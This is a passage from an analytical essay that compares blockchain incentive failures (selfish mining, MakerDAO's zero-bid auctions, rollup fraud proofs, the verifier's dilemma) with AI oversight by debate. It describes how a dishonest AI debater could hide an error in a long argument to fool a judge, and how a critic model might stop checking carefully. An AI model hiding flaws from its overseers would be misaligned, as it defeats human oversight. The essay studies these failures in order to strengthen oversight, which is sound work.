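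Qubic recovered some of the loss afterwards, because Monero adjusts its puzzle much more often than Bitcoin does, and the puzzle was easier for a while after each period of withholding. Lee and Kim estimate that this gained Qubic about 462 extra blocks. Even so, across the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0 percent fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

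The campaign followed the textbook strategy inconsistently. Qubic sometimes published its secret blocks earlier than that strategy would, and in at least eleven cases it mined two competing blocks at the same point in the ledger, which wasted its own work. But it won more ties than expected for its size in eight of the ten periods. A better-run campaign might have lost less, but a pool of that size with so little support from honest miners would probably still have lost, according to the formula.

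Monero's rewards therefore made the attack unprofitable without preventing it. One possible reason is that Qubic had its own token. Qubic reported selling the Monero it mined to buy back and destroy some of these tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. If the publicity raised the token's value, Qubic could have gained more than it lost in mining rewards, and Monero's rules could not account for that outside profit. Lee and Kim compare this with a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker benefits from damaging a rival currency.

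Price data offer little support for either idea. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by only 1.0 percent, while Qubic's token fell by 43.2 percent. But nobody knows how the token would have done without the campaign, and the attention may have been valuable in ways the price doesn't reflect.

Qubic's intentions are also hard to infer from what it did. Outsiders could not see its secret blocks as it found them, so Lee and Kim relied partly on timestamps that Qubic had written itself. Monero users also reconstructed some of the secret blocks and tried to release them early, and Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and leaving transactions out of the data it shared. Some releases that look strategic may have been reactions to this interference. It is clearer that withholding blocks reduced Qubic's rewards, because its yield was below its share of mining power in all 80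 ways that Lee and Kim redrew the boundaries of the periods.

### When the other bidders don't appear

MakerDAO's problem in March 2020 involved a much simpler strategy. MakerDAO is a lender that runs on Ethereum through smart contracts. Borrowers lock a valuable token, such as Ethereum's currency, ether, in a "vault" and receive Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the collateral loses too much value, the contracts auction it for Dai to repay the debt. The bidders, known as keepers, use automated programs. If ether is selling below its market value, a keeper can profit by outbidding the others, so competition should push the price up towards that value.

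On 12 and 13 March, as fear of the coronavirus spread through financial markets, ether lost more than half its value. Ethereum became so congested that transactions were slow and expensive, and often failed. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), only about four keepers were active. One, run by MakerDAO's own foundation, had technical problems and could not bid reliably for hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two began to bid almost nothing, and in many auctions nobody outbid them.

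The crash triggered 4,447 auctions on about 1,200 vaults, the largest of which lost 35,000 ether. ForkLog, citing the research company Whiterabbit, counts 1,462 auctions won with bids of zero, some of which sold as much as 50 ether. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* puts the resulting losses at $8.325 million. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that bidders took more than $8 million of ether essentially for free.

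MakerDAO was left about 5.4 million Dai short because the auctions had not raised enough to cover the loans. It made up nearly all of this by creating and selling new units of its governance token, which diluted the holdings of the people who vote on its rules. But The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reported in September that the borrowers would receive no compensation.

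Bidding zero was an obvious strategy, and the rules allowed it. MakerDAO's designers had relied on rival bidders to make it unprofitable. They mistakenly treated a fall in the price of ether and a shortage of bidders as separate problems, when the same crash could cause both. MakerDAO may have made things worse by cutting the minimum duration of a bid from three days to ten minutes, which gave rivals little time to respond on a congested network. Angry users asked why it had made the change. MakerDAO reported that it did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule out a coordinated attack.

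*Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) studied the first year of the system that handled these auctions and found that it worked well most of the time but had problems under stress. Tests in ordinary conditions would have made it look sound. AI debate could have a similar weakness because it, too, depends on a capable opponent. If the opponent fails on the questions that most need a debate, good results on easier questions will be weak evidence that the method is safe.

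### Terra and the use of a warning

TerraUSD was also meant to be worth a dollar, but it relied mainly on a trading rule instead of collateral. A holder could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a companion token. If the price of TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of Luna and gain two cents. These purchases would push the price back up.

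The rule worked only while people wanted Luna. Exchanging a million TerraUSD created 20,000 new Luna when Luna was worth $50, but two million when it was worth 50 cents. If many holders exchanged their TerraUSD at once, the new tokens would drive down Luna's price, so each further exchange would create even more of them. This happened in May 2022, when traders exchanged their TerraUSD as the rule encouraged them to, and both tokens lost almost all their value.

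Months before the collapse, the legal scholar Ryan Clements argued in *Built to Fail* (2021) that stablecoins of this kind are inherently fragile, because they need continuing demand and traders who are willing to restore the price. His warning did not stop the project or keep investors away.

Terra alone doesn't show that critics can reliably pick out designs that will fail. Eyal and Sirer's warning about Bitcoin was just as urgent, and the collapse they feared has not come. Someone who reads many such warnings can't easily tell which to act on, particularly when the project is still making money. A correct prediction helps only if people believe it and someone has both the power and a reason to change the design.

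### Automated searches for flaws

Two researchers discovered selfish mining through a good deal of algebra. Many blockchain projects lack the resources for that kind of study. In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to automate it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn more. A designer first writes a simulation of the blockchain, including what each participant can see and do. In the Bitcoin version, an attacker can give up its secret branch, wait, or publish enough blocks to tie with the public ledger or overtake it. The program then runs the simulation many times to look for a profitable strategy.

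Hou and colleagues first tested SquirRL on selfish mining by a single attacker in Bitcoin, for which other researchers had already calculated the best strategy. SquirRL came within 1 percent of the best reward, and it chose honest mining when the attacker was too small to profit from selfish mining. It also matched a known result for attacks between mining pools.

Hou and colleagues then studied competition between several attackers. Each attacker has to guess what the others are hiding, which creates too many possible situations for the older methods to handle. The best strategy for a lone attacker was no longer the best response once a rival used it too. With three attackers, none did better than it would have by mining honestly, even though the training had nudged them towards selfish behaviour. The paper presents this as a suggestion, not a proof, but it may be another reason why selfish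 mining was so rare.

SquirRL also found a new problem in a simplified version of Casper FFG, a voting system then planned for Ethereum. Validators voted to make blocks permanent and lost part of their deposits if they voted for the losing side. An earlier analysis had shown that honest voting was an equilibrium, so no validator with less than a third of the votes could gain by changing strategy alone. But that analysis considered voting without mining, and so missed an attack that combined the two. An attacker who also mined could use withheld blocks to leave honest voters on the losing side, which raised the attacker's relative voting rewards by up to 30 percent.

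SquirRL's search is only as reliable as its simulation. In an early version with several attackers, one of them sometimes earned less than an honest miner, apparently because the simulation always made attackers move after the honest miner, which put even an attacker trying to copy honest behaviour at a disadvantage. Hou and colleagues noticed the odd result and changed the timing. Had the error produced a more plausible number, they might have missed it. They also state that SquirRL can't prove a mechanism secure. Finding a profitable attack shows that the mechanism has a flaw, at least as modeled, but a profitable attack may still exist if SquirRL finds none.

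Later researchers have extended the method to transaction fees, proof of stake and miners who break the rules only in small ways. Allen and colleagues point out that these searches still often come with no guarantee that they have found the best attack. Some researchers have recently gone back to older, exact methods, which can establish how much power an attacker needs to profit, but only in models small enough to solve.

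Keller (2025), in *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols*, uses the exact approach and automates more of the preparation. A designer describes a blockchain's rules in a short program, and Keller's software builds the model and calculates the most profitable way to withhold blocks. Keller applied it to Bitcoin, two versions of Ethereum's former proof-of-work system, and two newer designs, GhostDAG and Parallel Proof-of-Work, in which a block can follow several earlier blocks instead of one. Even fairly small miners seemed able to profit from withholding in GhostDAG. Parallel Proof-of-Work was the most resistant of the five.

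Keller also found that the attacker's best strategy against GhostDAG and both versions of Ethereum involved maintaining several competing branches at once. The traditional model of selfish mining in Bitcoin allows only two branches, and attackers in Keller's model earned less under a similar restriction. An analyst who applied the two-branch assumption to the newer systems would have underestimated the danger, even if the calculations were correct.

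Keller's comparison guarantees finding the best strategy only within a limited model. To run on an ordinary laptop, it tracked no more than six blocks at a time. The proposed version of Parallel Proof-of-Work collects 51 votes, which also count as blocks, before each step of the ledger, so Keller analysed a much smaller version with three. Attackers in the model can withhold or ignore blocks but otherwise follow the rules, and they care only about mining rewards, so the calculation would leave out Qubic's possible gain from its own token.

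Other researchers have modeled rewards more realistically. Ethereum uses a shared random value to choose which validators will propose blocks, and a validator who can influence that value may win extra turns. The rewards for a turn vary widely, partly because of MEV. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) shows how to calculate strategies that come within a chosen margin of the best possible when rewards vary this way. It still assumes that there is only one attacker and that the attacker's rewards after an honest validator's turn are unrelated to those before it.

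Analyses are still often limited to one mechanism at a time. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) notes that automated tools such as CheckMate verify strategic properties of isolated protocols, and it proposes a way to analyse several connected protocols together. This would help with problems like the one in Casper FFG, where both parts were known, but less with outside profits that the analyst doesn't know about.

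AI agents have recently become good at a related task, analyzing and designing consensus protocols, which keep copies of a database in agreement. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of published ideas and a system for writing computer-checked proofs about these protocols. The agents found four previously unreported flaws in existing protocols. They also designed and verified a faster protocol in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $198.69.

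These flaws concerned correctness, not incentives. A designer can state exactly what it means for copies of a database to agree, and a proof can then cover every possible run of the model. An incentive proof also needs an account of what each participant wants and what it could earn elsewhere. Agents may make it much easier to search the strategies in a model, but somebody still has to decide what the model includes. Burgelin and colleagues likewise conclude that their agents needed human experts before, during and after the search.

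### What each view gains

Selfish mining is good evidence for people who want to oversee AI mainly through incentives. Eyal and Sirer found the strategy by studying published rules, and their formula correctly implied that Qubic would lose mining rewards when it tried the strategy twelve years later. Tools that search for profitable strategies have since become faster and can handle more complicated systems. A developer could use them to test an oversight scheme before giving any AI system a reason to exploit it.

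The MakerDAO case better supports the view that incentives should have institutions around them. After the crash, its token holders voted to change the auction rules and accept a new kind of collateral, which the existing program could not have done by itself. However, MakerDAO's governance had also contributed to the problem by shortening the bidding time. Terra also suggests that people who can intervene may ignore good advice while a project is profitable.

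Sceptics can reply that none of these cases resembles an AI system closely enough. A Bitcoin miner has only a few useful moves, so a computer can search them thoroughly, but an AI debater can write more arguments than anyone could list. This should make profitable strategies harder to foresee, although an AI developer can at least run repeated trials on the actual model. These trials help less if the model behaves differently outside them, or if they leave out conditions like those of March 2020.

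Better evidence would come from comparing predictions with what happened afterwards. Researchers could take a large sample of economic attacks on blockchain projects, such as the 276 that Wu and colleagues collected, and check how often someone had published the weakness beforehand. They would also need to count the warnings that were not followed by an attack, since a critic who warns about every project will sometimes be right.

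A team testing an incentive scheme for AI oversight could publish a list of the profitable strategies it expects, then train several models against the scheme and record every exploit not on the list. Some trials should include absent or failing opponents and rewards from outside the scheme. If unexpected exploits stopped appearing as the search continued, even in those trials, developers would have reason to rely more on incentives. If new kinds kept appearing, they would need safeguards that work against strategies nobody has described.

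## Will anyone do the checking?

A mechanism can survive a strategy its designers never thought of if somebody notices the damage in time and can prove it. Challenge games, which accept a claim unless someone disputes it, depend on this. They save a great deal of work when claims are true, but then a person who checks faithfully may never earn anything. AI debate also needs someone to find the false step, but it rewards the search differently.

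### How a rollup settles a dispute

Some of the most valuable challenge games protect optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and post the results to it. They are called "optimistic" because Ethereum accepts the results without recomputing them unless someone objects. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

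Arbitrum calls its procedure BoLD. About once an hour, a participant called a proposer posts a claim on Ethereum about the rollup's latest state, including how much everyone owns. The proposer must first deposit 3,600 ether, worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used in its October 2024 calculations. If nobody objects within about seven days, the claim becomes final, users can withdraw money based on it, and the proposer can take back the deposit.

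Suppose Bob posts a false claim and Alice answers with the correct one. Rerunning the whole computation on Ethereum would be impractical, so Alice and Bob have to narrow down their disagreement. In a toy computation of 1,024 steps, they agree about the start and disagree about the end. Each commits to a record of the computer's memory after step 512. If the two records match, the error is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. They keep halving the range until, after ten rounds, one step remains. A smart contract on Ethereum executes that step, which might be a single addition, and whoever had the wrong result forfeits the deposit.

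A real dispute on Arbitrum can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, or about 590 quintillion, but halving that range 69 times narrows it to a single step. Arbitrum divides the search into three levels, from blocks of transactions to long runs of steps to single steps. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays an example from its test network. Participants must deposit a further 555 ether to move to the second level and another 79 to move to the third, to stop an attacker from overwhelming honest participants with false claims. Arbitrum estimates that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar spent on the defence, even when Ethereum's fees are very high.

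Each deposit backs a version of events, no matter who paid it. If Alice goes offline during a dispute, Charlie can continue her side without having spoken to her. One honest participant with enough money can therefore, in principle, defeat any number of dishonest ones.

Even a hopeless challenge can delay every pending withdrawal by another week. Arbitrum calculated that if users wanted to withdraw all of the roughly $3.4 billion then in its main network, a week's delay would cost them about $3.27 million in lost returns. It set the proposer's deposit well above that loss.

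The method is older than blockchains. Feige and Kilian (1997) studied a judge with limited computing power who hears two powerful rivals argue opposite sides. Canetti and colleagues (2013) applied a similar model to a customer who hands a computation to servers that might return false results. If two servers return different answers, the customer can look for the first step where their computations diverge and check only that step, an approach called refereed delegation of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites both works as forerunners of AI debate, which replaces the program with an argument in ordinary language and the smart contract with a human judge.

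### The verifier's dilemma

Alice can start a dispute only if she knows that Bob's claim is false, and she can find that out only by processing the rollup's transactions herself. If Bob and the other proposers never lie, she pays for the computers and earns nothing. She may sensibly stop checking, and if everyone else does the same, a false claim will succeed, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard for non-blockchain solutions*, an entry on an Ethereum research forum, compares it to policing: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

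Economists study this kind of problem as an inspection game. Suppose checking a claim costs $1 and catching a false one pays $1,000. If a share *q* of claims is false, someone who checks them all makes an average profit per claim of

1,000*q* − 1 dollars.

When one claim in 500 is false, checking earns an average of $1 per claim, so people check and fraud becomes unprofitable. If the rate then falls to one in 2,000, checking loses 50 cents per claim, so people stop checking and fraud becomes profitable again. The two sides balance only when *q*, the share of claims that are false, is 1 in 1,000, because that is when checkers break even. At that rate, a rollup that posted a claim every hour would have about nine false claims a year.

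It seems natural to respond with a larger fine. But a proposer weighs the fine against the chance of getting caught, and in this game that chance depends on what the checkers decide to do. If a false claim brings in a gain *G* when nobody checks it and costs a fine *F* when somebody does, the proposer is indifferent when the share of claims checked is

*G* / (*G* + *F*).

The table assumes that a successful false claim is worth $1 million and that checking still costs $1.

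| Fine | Reward for catching a false claim | Claims checked | False claims per million | False claims per million that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| $9 million | $1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| $99 million | $1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 990 |
| $9 million | $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 90 |

A larger fine deters proposers at first. But as fraud becomes rarer, checking no longer pays, so checkers do less of it until fraud is as common as before. Fraud then succeeds more often because fewer people are checking. Only a larger reward for checkers or a cheaper check reduces the number of false claims. In the earlier game with two validators, a penalty worked because the chance of getting caught was fixed. A fine can also work here if somebody commits to checking a certain share of claims and keeps doing so even when they all turn out to be true.

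Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, gives a formal version in which the checker can also challenge a claim without examining it, and loses a deposit if the claim was true. A successful checker receives half of the proposer's stake, so a larger stake raises both the fine and the reward, which reduces fraud but doesn't eliminate it. In Landis's example, a theft is worth 24 times the stake and a check costs one twenty-fourth of the stake. Landis offers an equilibrium in which about 30 percent of claims are false, but this is a mistake, because a checker facing that much fraud would do better to check every time. In the corrected equilibrium, one claim in 12 is false and the checker examines 96 percent of claims. The correction doesn't change Landis's main conclusion that the rules don't produce an outcome in which everyone is honest.

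One of Landis's remedies is to have a smart contract check claims at random. To make fraud unprofitable at the same ratio of 24 to 1, the contract would have to check more than 96 percent of claims, which saves very little. Another remedy is to plant deliberate errors for checkers to find. But somebody has to pay the resulting fines, and checkers might learn which proposers plant errors and check only their claims.

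### Paying people to look

A rollup could take the checker's reward from the cheater's deposit, but the same money can't fully serve both purposes. A dishonest proposer might also control the account that wins the challenge, under another name, and so collect the reward. If the winner receives a share α of a deposit *D*, the real fine falls to

(1 − α)*D*.

If winners receive everything, such a proposer loses almost nothing. Lee (2025) analyses this problem in *Hollow Victory* and finds that most rollups promise challengers nearly all of the deposit. Lee shows that a malicious proposer can also exploit competition between honest challengers to leave the winner with close to zero profit. The paper recommends holding rewards in escrow for a time and having challengers commit to their evidence before revealing it. Lee's results come from a model, and the paper does not report that anyone has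 carried out such an attack on a live rollup.

Arbitrum protects the fine by keeping the reward small. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that only 1 percent of confiscated deposits goes to the defenders, because with a larger reward an attacker could sometimes profit by placing the honest deposits too. The rest goes to a treasury whose voters decide how to use it. One percent of a 3,600-ether deposit is 36 ether, or about $92,000 at the October 2024 price. The defenders share it in proportion to the money they put up, so someone who discovered the fraud but made no deposit would get nothing.

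People check for other reasons. Landis points out that frequent traders and application developers often run their own copy of the rollup because they need its data. Many of them would also lose money if a false claim went through. Arbitrum's standard software automatically compares claims with its own results, so an extra check costs these users almost nothing. The inspection game predicts very little fraud when checking costs so little.

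But the software's default mode only raises an alert. An outsider who wanted to dispute a false claim from scratch would need deposits of at least 4,234 ether, or about $10.8 million at the same price. A winner gets the money back, but few people have that much to lend at short notice. Arbitrum has therefore written contracts that let strangers pool their deposits, and it plans to pay active proposers interest of around 3 to 4 percent a year. It also envisages its foundation running a proposer as a public service. These arrangements make it easier to dispute a false claim once someone has found it, but they don't pay anyone to find one. Arbitrum concedes that the protocol gives no incentive for ordinary checking and that honest users may each leave the job to someone else.

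#### Testing whether checkers are awake

Several researchers have suggested paying people for the act of checking itself. Landis proposes hiding small rewards in the data where only a proper check would find them. If their average value at least covers the cost of the check, checking is worthwhile even when every proposer is honest.

In *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025), the contract sometimes tests a registered checker chosen at random. The proposer's claim includes a short fingerprint of the rollup's state, and the checker must supply the two values that combine to produce it. Anyone who has processed the transactions has these values ready. A checker who doesn't answer in time pays a penalty, and an answer that conflicts with the claim starts a dispute.

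The test avoids the dilemma because a lazy checker can lose money even when there is no fraud. If checking costs $1 per claim and the penalty is $1,000, checking pays once the chance of being tested on a claim exceeds one in 1,000. Lee calculates that penalties below $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1 percent of periods could keep all the checkers attentive and the proposers honest. The calculation assumes that the checkers are alike and that a checker chosen for a test can't copy the answer.

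*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses the problem of checkers copying answers. Each checker, called a watchtower, combines a full record of the computation with its own secret key, so no two produce the same proof. A proof wins a bounty if it happens to fall below a set threshold, much as in Bitcoin mining. Watchtowers can also earn money by exposing one another's false proofs. If they act independently, checking diligently is the only equilibrium.

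If watchtowers can make agreements, however, one could do the work and share the result, or all of them could agree on a made-up answer. Sheng and colleagues find that such collusion tends to win out. They propose rewarding any member who secretly reports the group, so that no watchtower will risk joining one. The team, which worked at a company building such a network, ran the system with ten operators on three continents, watching test versions of Optimism and Base. The trial showed that the system needed little extra computing, but it couldn't show whether the operators would resist a valuable opportunity to collude.

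#### Silencing the defender

A checker who finds fraud also has to get each move in the dispute onto Ethereum before time runs out. Berger and colleagues consider an attacker who bribes the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave the defender's moves out. The defender needs only a few successes, while the attacker has to win nearly every block. If the waiting period lasts *T* blocks, the defence needs *N* moves and the defender's budget is *D*, the attacker can guarantee victory only with a budget of at least

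*D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*.

Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, or 50,400 in a week. If a defence took 70 moves, the attacker would need about 720 times the defender's budget with a one-week waiting period, but only about 100 times with a one-day period. Much of the protection therefore comes from the long wait that annoys users. The model gives the attacker an advantage by letting it see each bid before answering. Even so, the budget an attacker needs is a multiple of the defender's, so a rollup that holds billions still needs defenders with substantial funds. Three of the four researchers work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

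### What happened in practice

For most of its history, Arbitrum did not test whether strangers would keep checking. Until 12 February 2025, only proposers on an approved list could post claims or challenge them on its main network. Landis said in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because the leading rollups still controlled who processed their transactions. Years without a successful fraud under those conditions are weak evidence that the incentives work, since the approved companies also had reputations and contracts to protect.

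Optimism opened its version, which it calls fault proofs, to everyone on 10 June 2024. The system had been running on a test network since 19 March, and a developer reported in Optimism's *Protocol Upgrade #7* that every dispute there had ended correctly. Outside auditors then found a series of flaws, which nobody had exploited. The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported on 17 August that Optimism had gone back to a single trusted proposer.

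Mofi, an engineer at the developer OP Labs, listed the flaws in *Upgrade Proposal #10*. Two counted as highly severe on the scale Optimism uses when it pays outsiders for reporting bugs. One could have let a challenger defeat a true claim with evidence about the wrong block. A less severe flaw involved two incompatible time limits. An honest challenger could have lost a deposit because of it, though the dispute as a whole would still have ended correctly. These were code flaws under the earlier categories, but they also undermined the incentives, because anyone deciding whether to check a claim would have had to allow for the chance of being right and still losing money.

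OP Labs had not required an outside audit of the dispute contracts before launch. It reasoned that a bug would not endanger users' money because the Optimism Foundation could cancel a bad result or fall back on the trusted proposer. For the same reason, it proposed to release the repairs without an outside review. One commenter objected that repairs to known bugs should have an audit, and that if the network often had to use its fallback, its safety would depend mostly on the people in charge and the challenge game would lose much of its purpose. The fallback also delayed ordinary users by cancelling their pending withdrawals. Mofi estimated that someone who had started a withdrawal six days before the upgrade would wait 13 days in total.

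Optimism later restored open challenges, and its developers found two more flaws, described in Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities*. Both involved calculations that could run on the rollup but were too large for Ethereum to check in one transaction. A dispute could have been correctly narrowed to a single step that Ethereum was unable to execute. One flaw affected live networks and the other only test networks, and nobody exploited either.

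Optimism rated both as medium in severity, partly because an attacker would have needed about 300 ether in deposits to try. The operators could have detected the false result, cancelled the game and let the attacker lose the money. Optimism calls this power a strong deterrent, and it probably is, but it depends on people who watch the system and can overrule it. Optimism says it designs its safeguards on the assumption that the proof system contains bugs. No market rewards the operators for watching, so their attention depends on salaries, reputation and the money they would lose if the network failed.

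The waiting period also relies on people. Arbitrum and Optimism allow about a week because many in the Ethereum community believe nobody could censor the network for longer than that before users organised a response. Base no longer relies on step-by-step disputes alone. According to its documentation, challengers now back their objections with cryptographic or secure-hardware proofs.

### When a debater can't find the flaw

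Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate in 2018 to train models on questions too hard for people to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large change to a computer program. One model writes the change and another reviews it critically. The reviewer claims that a particular function gives a wrong answer. The author traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which uses code from a shared library. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, which a human can check in a minute without understanding the rest.

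The 2018 proposal argued mathematically that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can correctly settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Some of these problems might take a computer an astronomically long time to solve. But perfect play could require unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

A dishonest debater may be able to hide a mistake in a long argument. If one of 100 steps is false and nobody can tell which, the honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can only guess where the argument fails and will name the right step one time in 100. A dishonest debater can create this problem even when the original question is easy, by breaking it into very hard ones. Barnes described this obfuscated-argument problem in 2020, and it arose in her experiments without anyone trying to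 produce it.

Rollups avoid this problem because both sides can rerun the same program. Each time the dispute is halved, Alice can calculate the correct result at the midpoint and check whether Bob's matches. A debate about a legal contract or a research plan has no program to rerun, so the honest side may be unable to make this check, which repeated halving depends on.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The debates are "doubly-efficient" because the judge's work is manageable too. For a computation that takes *T* steps and *S* memory, one of their protocols requires roughly *T* log *T* work from the debaters and *S* log *T* from the judge. The number of questions put to a human doesn't grow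 with *T*, so a person could help train a model that writes long contracts by judging a few sentences from each.

In return, the debater has to write out the reasoning in enough detail that a patient human could check all of it. In the software example, the author would need to document why every part of the program works, answering any possible criticism in advance. This removes much of the appeal of debate, which was supposed to let the two sides go straight to the point in dispute.

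#### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the shorter format and changes the second debater's job. A prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Bob doesn't have to find a flaw. If neither of them can find one, Bob wins because Alice can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable.

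Suppose Alice's conclusion holds only if all 100 of her smaller claims are true, and Bob thinks each is 99 percent likely. If errors in the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so Bob's estimates imply that the conclusion is probably false. If Alice is dishonest and has hidden a mistake, she has no good reply. But even if she is honest and all her claims are true, she will struggle to show that Bob is wrong, because each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, which is very hard to prove.

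The paper therefore guarantees success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion needed only 80 of the 100 claims, Bob could reject it only by making many of his estimates far too low, and Alice could challenge one of those. Safety doesn't depend on stability, because an honest Bob can defeat any false argument, on average, with about as much computing as Alice used. But some true conclusions may have no stable argument that a model can find, and the method will reject those, which makes it less useful.

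This trade-off is reasonable when a wrong approval would be dangerous. It resembles the way engineers treat a design that works only if every part performs exactly as expected. It is unclear how much useful work would fail the test, because long proofs and large programs often depend on every step. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who became co-authors found and corrected the error, which seems to be a small example of checking that worked without a bounty.

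*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to relying on two debaters. Debate requires models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful, and it assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The paper instead has the judge question a single debater. Others have proved that this fails for some computations that rely on human judgement, because when a conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all.

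Chen and colleagues avoid the obstacle in two special cases. The simpler is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. The judge can then check a sample, and in one version the number of human answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the result can tolerate. For a tolerance of 1 percent, that is on the order of 100 answers, however many the computation used. The other case requires the source of answers to have a particular algebraic structure, which a database can be given but human judgement lacks.

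Robustness and stability both rule out conclusions that depend on one fragile detail. A rollup can't accept that restriction, because a single false step in 590 quintillion might let a thief take someone else's savings. Random sampling would be useless there, so the participants have to be able to find the exact step.

Experiments have not yet shown how serious the hidden-flaw problem is. Most have used language models as both the debaters and the judge, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they have shown some positive signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. These questions have known answers, so the results are easy to score. But success on them is little evidence of how well debate works for long arguments in which neither debater can locate the error, which the newer theory tries to address.

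### Paid to object

In the usual training setup for debate, one model's gain is the other's loss. The critic earns a reward for winning whether errors are common or rare, and a developer can run a critic on every answer without relying on individuals to decide that checking is worth the expense. The verifier's dilemma therefore threatens debate much less than it threatens a rollup, where people volunteer to check and the protocol seldom pays them.

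A different problem is that a critic in a debate has to argue its side even when the other side is right. Unfounded challenges should be rare in a rollup, because a user who challenges a true claim loses a deposit. But when a critic reviews a program with no mistakes, its best chance of winning is to make a correct line look wrong, and the judge has to notice this every time. More checking is therefore an improvement only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

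A milder form of the dilemma could also return during training. Once the first model is nearly always right, its critic sees few real errors and mostly practices arguing against true statements, so it might become worse at noticing a genuine flaw. This is a conjecture, but a simple safeguard is to plant errors, as Landis suggested for rollups. Developers would avoid the difficulties that Landis foresaw, because they lose no deposit when the critic finds a planted error and can mix such errors into every model's work so that the critic can't tell where to look.

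After training, debate works much more like a challenge game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest that a developer would keep running the debate but drop the human judges, and would trust the first model's answer unless the second pointed out a flaw. Silence then counts as approval, as it does on Arbitrum. The developer can't tell from silence whether the critic found nothing wrong or stopped looking carefully, and can only find out by testing it with a known error. The developer also has to keep paying for the second model, and after a year without a serious objection, dropping it will look like an easy way to save money.

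The rollup record applies most directly to AI services that leave checking to volunteers. Under TAO's deposit scheme, for example, a challenger has to rerun an expensive neural network to find out whether its output is false. That may cost far more than the roughly $2.50 that Arbitrum estimates for the computing in the heaviest part of one of its disputes. If a check costs $10 and catching a false answer earns $1,000, the inspection game settles at one false answer in 100. Larger deposits from the service's operators would not lower that rate unless the challengers' reward rose too. If a customer or regulator committed to rechecking a fixed share of answers, the service would no longer depend on volunteers, and the operators' deposits would help deter false answers.

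## Can the judge be trusted when money depends on the verdict?

A rollup dispute ends with a computation small enough for a smart contract to run, but few disputes about the outside world can be settled that way. If two people disagree about whether a peace deal is permanent, or whether an AI agent did careless work, someone has to look at the evidence and decide, and one side will lose money. Much of the recent evidence on how such judges behave comes from Polymarket, a prediction market that handled more than $33 billion in trades in 2025. When its users dispute the result of a bet, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA usually settle the dispute by vote.

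### How a disputed bet reaches a vote

A winning token on Polymarket pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. Once the result seems known, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposed outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

The first dispute only leads to a new proposal, so that one person's small mistake doesn't hold up the market, according to UMA's documentation. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. They discuss it on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about two more days, with one vote for each token they have staked.

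Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winning side. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winning vote in such a system defines the correct answer, so there is no independent check if somebody manipulates the vote.

As in Kleros, voters are rewarded for choosing the winning answer. Suppose a voter thinks the right answer is No but sees a 70 percent chance that Yes will win. If the reward for winning equals the penalty for losing, the voter can expect to earn more by choosing Yes.

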